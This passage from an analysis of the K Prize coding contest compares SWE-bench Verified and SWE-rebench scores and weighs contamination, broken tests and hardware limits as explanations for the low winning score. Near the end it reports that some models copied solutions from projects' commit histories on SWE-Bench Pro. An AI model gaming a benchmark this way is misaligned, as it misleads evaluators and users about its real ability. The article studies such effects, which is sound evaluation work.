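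The table compares later models' scores on Verified with their scores on new issues. The Verified scores come from Vals AI. The new-issue scores are from SWE-rebench, with January's as reported by the news site AI-Radar and February's from SWE-rebench's own leaderboard.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2026 | SWE-rebench, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
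| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 43.8% | 57.4% |

All four did worse on new issues, but by very different amounts. The largest drop was MiniMax M2.5's in January, when it scored a little over half of what it had on Verified. GPT-5 fell by a similar proportion, from 69.0% on Verified to 36.3% on SWE-rebench's September 2025 issues at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b barely fell, from 33.6% on Verified to 33.3% on the February issues.

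The two tests use different scaffolds and settings, so contamination is only one possible cause of these drops. Even if contamination caused all of them, it would roughly halve a score. Half of 75% is still about five times the K Prize winner's 7.5%, and half of 34% is more than twice as much.

OpenAI's 2026 audit does little to change this. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, but it didn't estimate the size of the effect.

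### Harder issues and unfair tests

The K Prize issues may also have been harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, where a programmer should be able to fix 455 of the 500 problems within an hour. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5 solved 84% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes but only 26% of those rated at one to four hours. Konwinski hasn't published difficulty ratings for the 120 K Prize issues, so this explanation is unproven.

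Every model in the table also scored 14 to 21 points higher on February's issues than on January's. Some of that rise came from changes in method. In February, SWE-rebench's maintainers removed the 80-step limit on each problem. They also began to supply the names of functions that the tests call directly, for some tasks where a correct patch might otherwise fail.

Tests can also be unfair because they check for fixes that the problem doesn't mention. One problem in Verified comes from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The maintainers had fixed three bugs in a function with a single pull request, but the problem describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The K Prize pipeline could easily pick up an issue like this.

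OpenAI found the same trouble in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that it had recommended as a replacement for Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which use four programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. One task asks for a single space at the start of each line, but its hidden tests accept only two spaces.

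If 30% of the K Prize issues were broken and unsolvable, 84 fair issues would remain, and the winner's nine correct solutions would give a score of 10.7%. A much more pessimistic assumption is that the proportion of fair issues was the same as when OpenAI built Verified, keeping 500 of the 1,699 issues it reviewed. That would leave about 35 fair issues and raise the winner's score to 26%.

The second figure is almost certainly too high, because models solve many of the problems that OpenAI dropped. Broken tests can also raise a system's score. In 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, OpenAI's reviewers judged the main fault to be tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Unfair tests may well have lowered the winner's score, but even on the pessimistic assumption, it stays far below 75%.

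### Older, smaller models and little time

The limits on the entries probably mattered most. On the same spring 2025 issues from SWE-rebench, GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, so the choice of model alone could more than double a score. K Prize entrants couldn't use GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Maverick came out after the deadline and would also have been too large for the contest's four small GPUs.

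The models that fitted on those GPUs and did well on SWE-bench came out after entries closed. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, an open-weight system with 32 billion parameters, scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The top Verified score rose from 55% in December 2024 to 75% in July 2025, so comparing the frozen March entries with July's leaderboard puts the entries at a disadvantage.

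Entries were also short of time. A capable system fixes a bug in many small steps, such as searching for a function, reading a file, making a change and running a test. In SWE-rebench's February run, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 84 steps per problem. If the limits reported in the launch discussion are right, a K Prize entry with a 32-billion-parameter model could write at most about 5,600 tokens in five minutes. Over 84 steps, that is about 67 tokens per step, enough for a short command but little reasoning. Storing the parameters at 4 bits would raise the figure to about 270, not counting the time spent running tests.

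More time to reason can raise a model's score considerably. When SWE-rebench's maintainers ran gpt-oss-120b at its high-effort setting in December 2025, its score nearly doubled. Small models can also be slow. Qwen 3.8 27B, a 2026 model small enough to fit on the K Prize machines, took an average of ten minutes per problem in Vals AI's tests, about twice the time K Prize entries reportedly had.

These limits, together with the penalty for wrong patches, could plausibly explain why the winner scored 7.5% when GPT-4.1 scored 26.7% on new issues. Running the winning system on the same 120 issues with more time, or with a larger model in the same scaffold, would settle the question, but nobody has published such a test.

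### How later models do on new issues

Small open models improved quickly after the first round. On SWE-rebench's 57 issues from February 2026, Qwen3.5-27B solved 58.9%, about six percentage points behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.6. At 16 bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs 54 GB of memory, so it would fit on the K Prize's four GPUs. It might not finish in time, since it processed an average of 2.6 million tokens per problem, mostly earlier text processed again. But the main obstacle in 2025 was that no small open model was good enough at fixing bugs, and within a year that had largely changed.

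Scores on new issues were still far below 90% in that run. SWE-rebench also reports the share of problems a model solves in at least one of its five attempts, and the highest in February was 75.4%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the October 2025 issues, all the models together solved 72.5% at least once, which left more than a quarter that no model solved in any attempt. Some of those were presumably hard, and others may have had tests that no reasonable patch would pass.

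SWE-rebench has since added 110 tasks from March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. The news site TheWinCentral reported that GPT-5.5 solved more tasks on the benchmark than Claude Opus 4.8, using fewer tokens and steps.

Scores on the older benchmarks rose much further. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 86.0%. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguished between the best ones.

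Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The model failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged close to impossible. It probably remembered some details from its training data, given what the audit found in earlier models. It may also have become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some of the problems.

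On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark after finding broken tasks in it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code.

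### Plans for a second round

Konwinski's team was already preparing another phase when entries closed in March 2025. He told entrants that they couldn't submit anything during the "competition downtime", but didn't say when it would end. After the result, he said he expected future rounds to push developers to adapt and improve their systems, according to Latif.

In May 2026, the Laude Institute's terms of service still listed KPrize.ai as a site for "online code competitions". The entry has no dates or rules for a second round, and the institute may have just left it in place after the first round.
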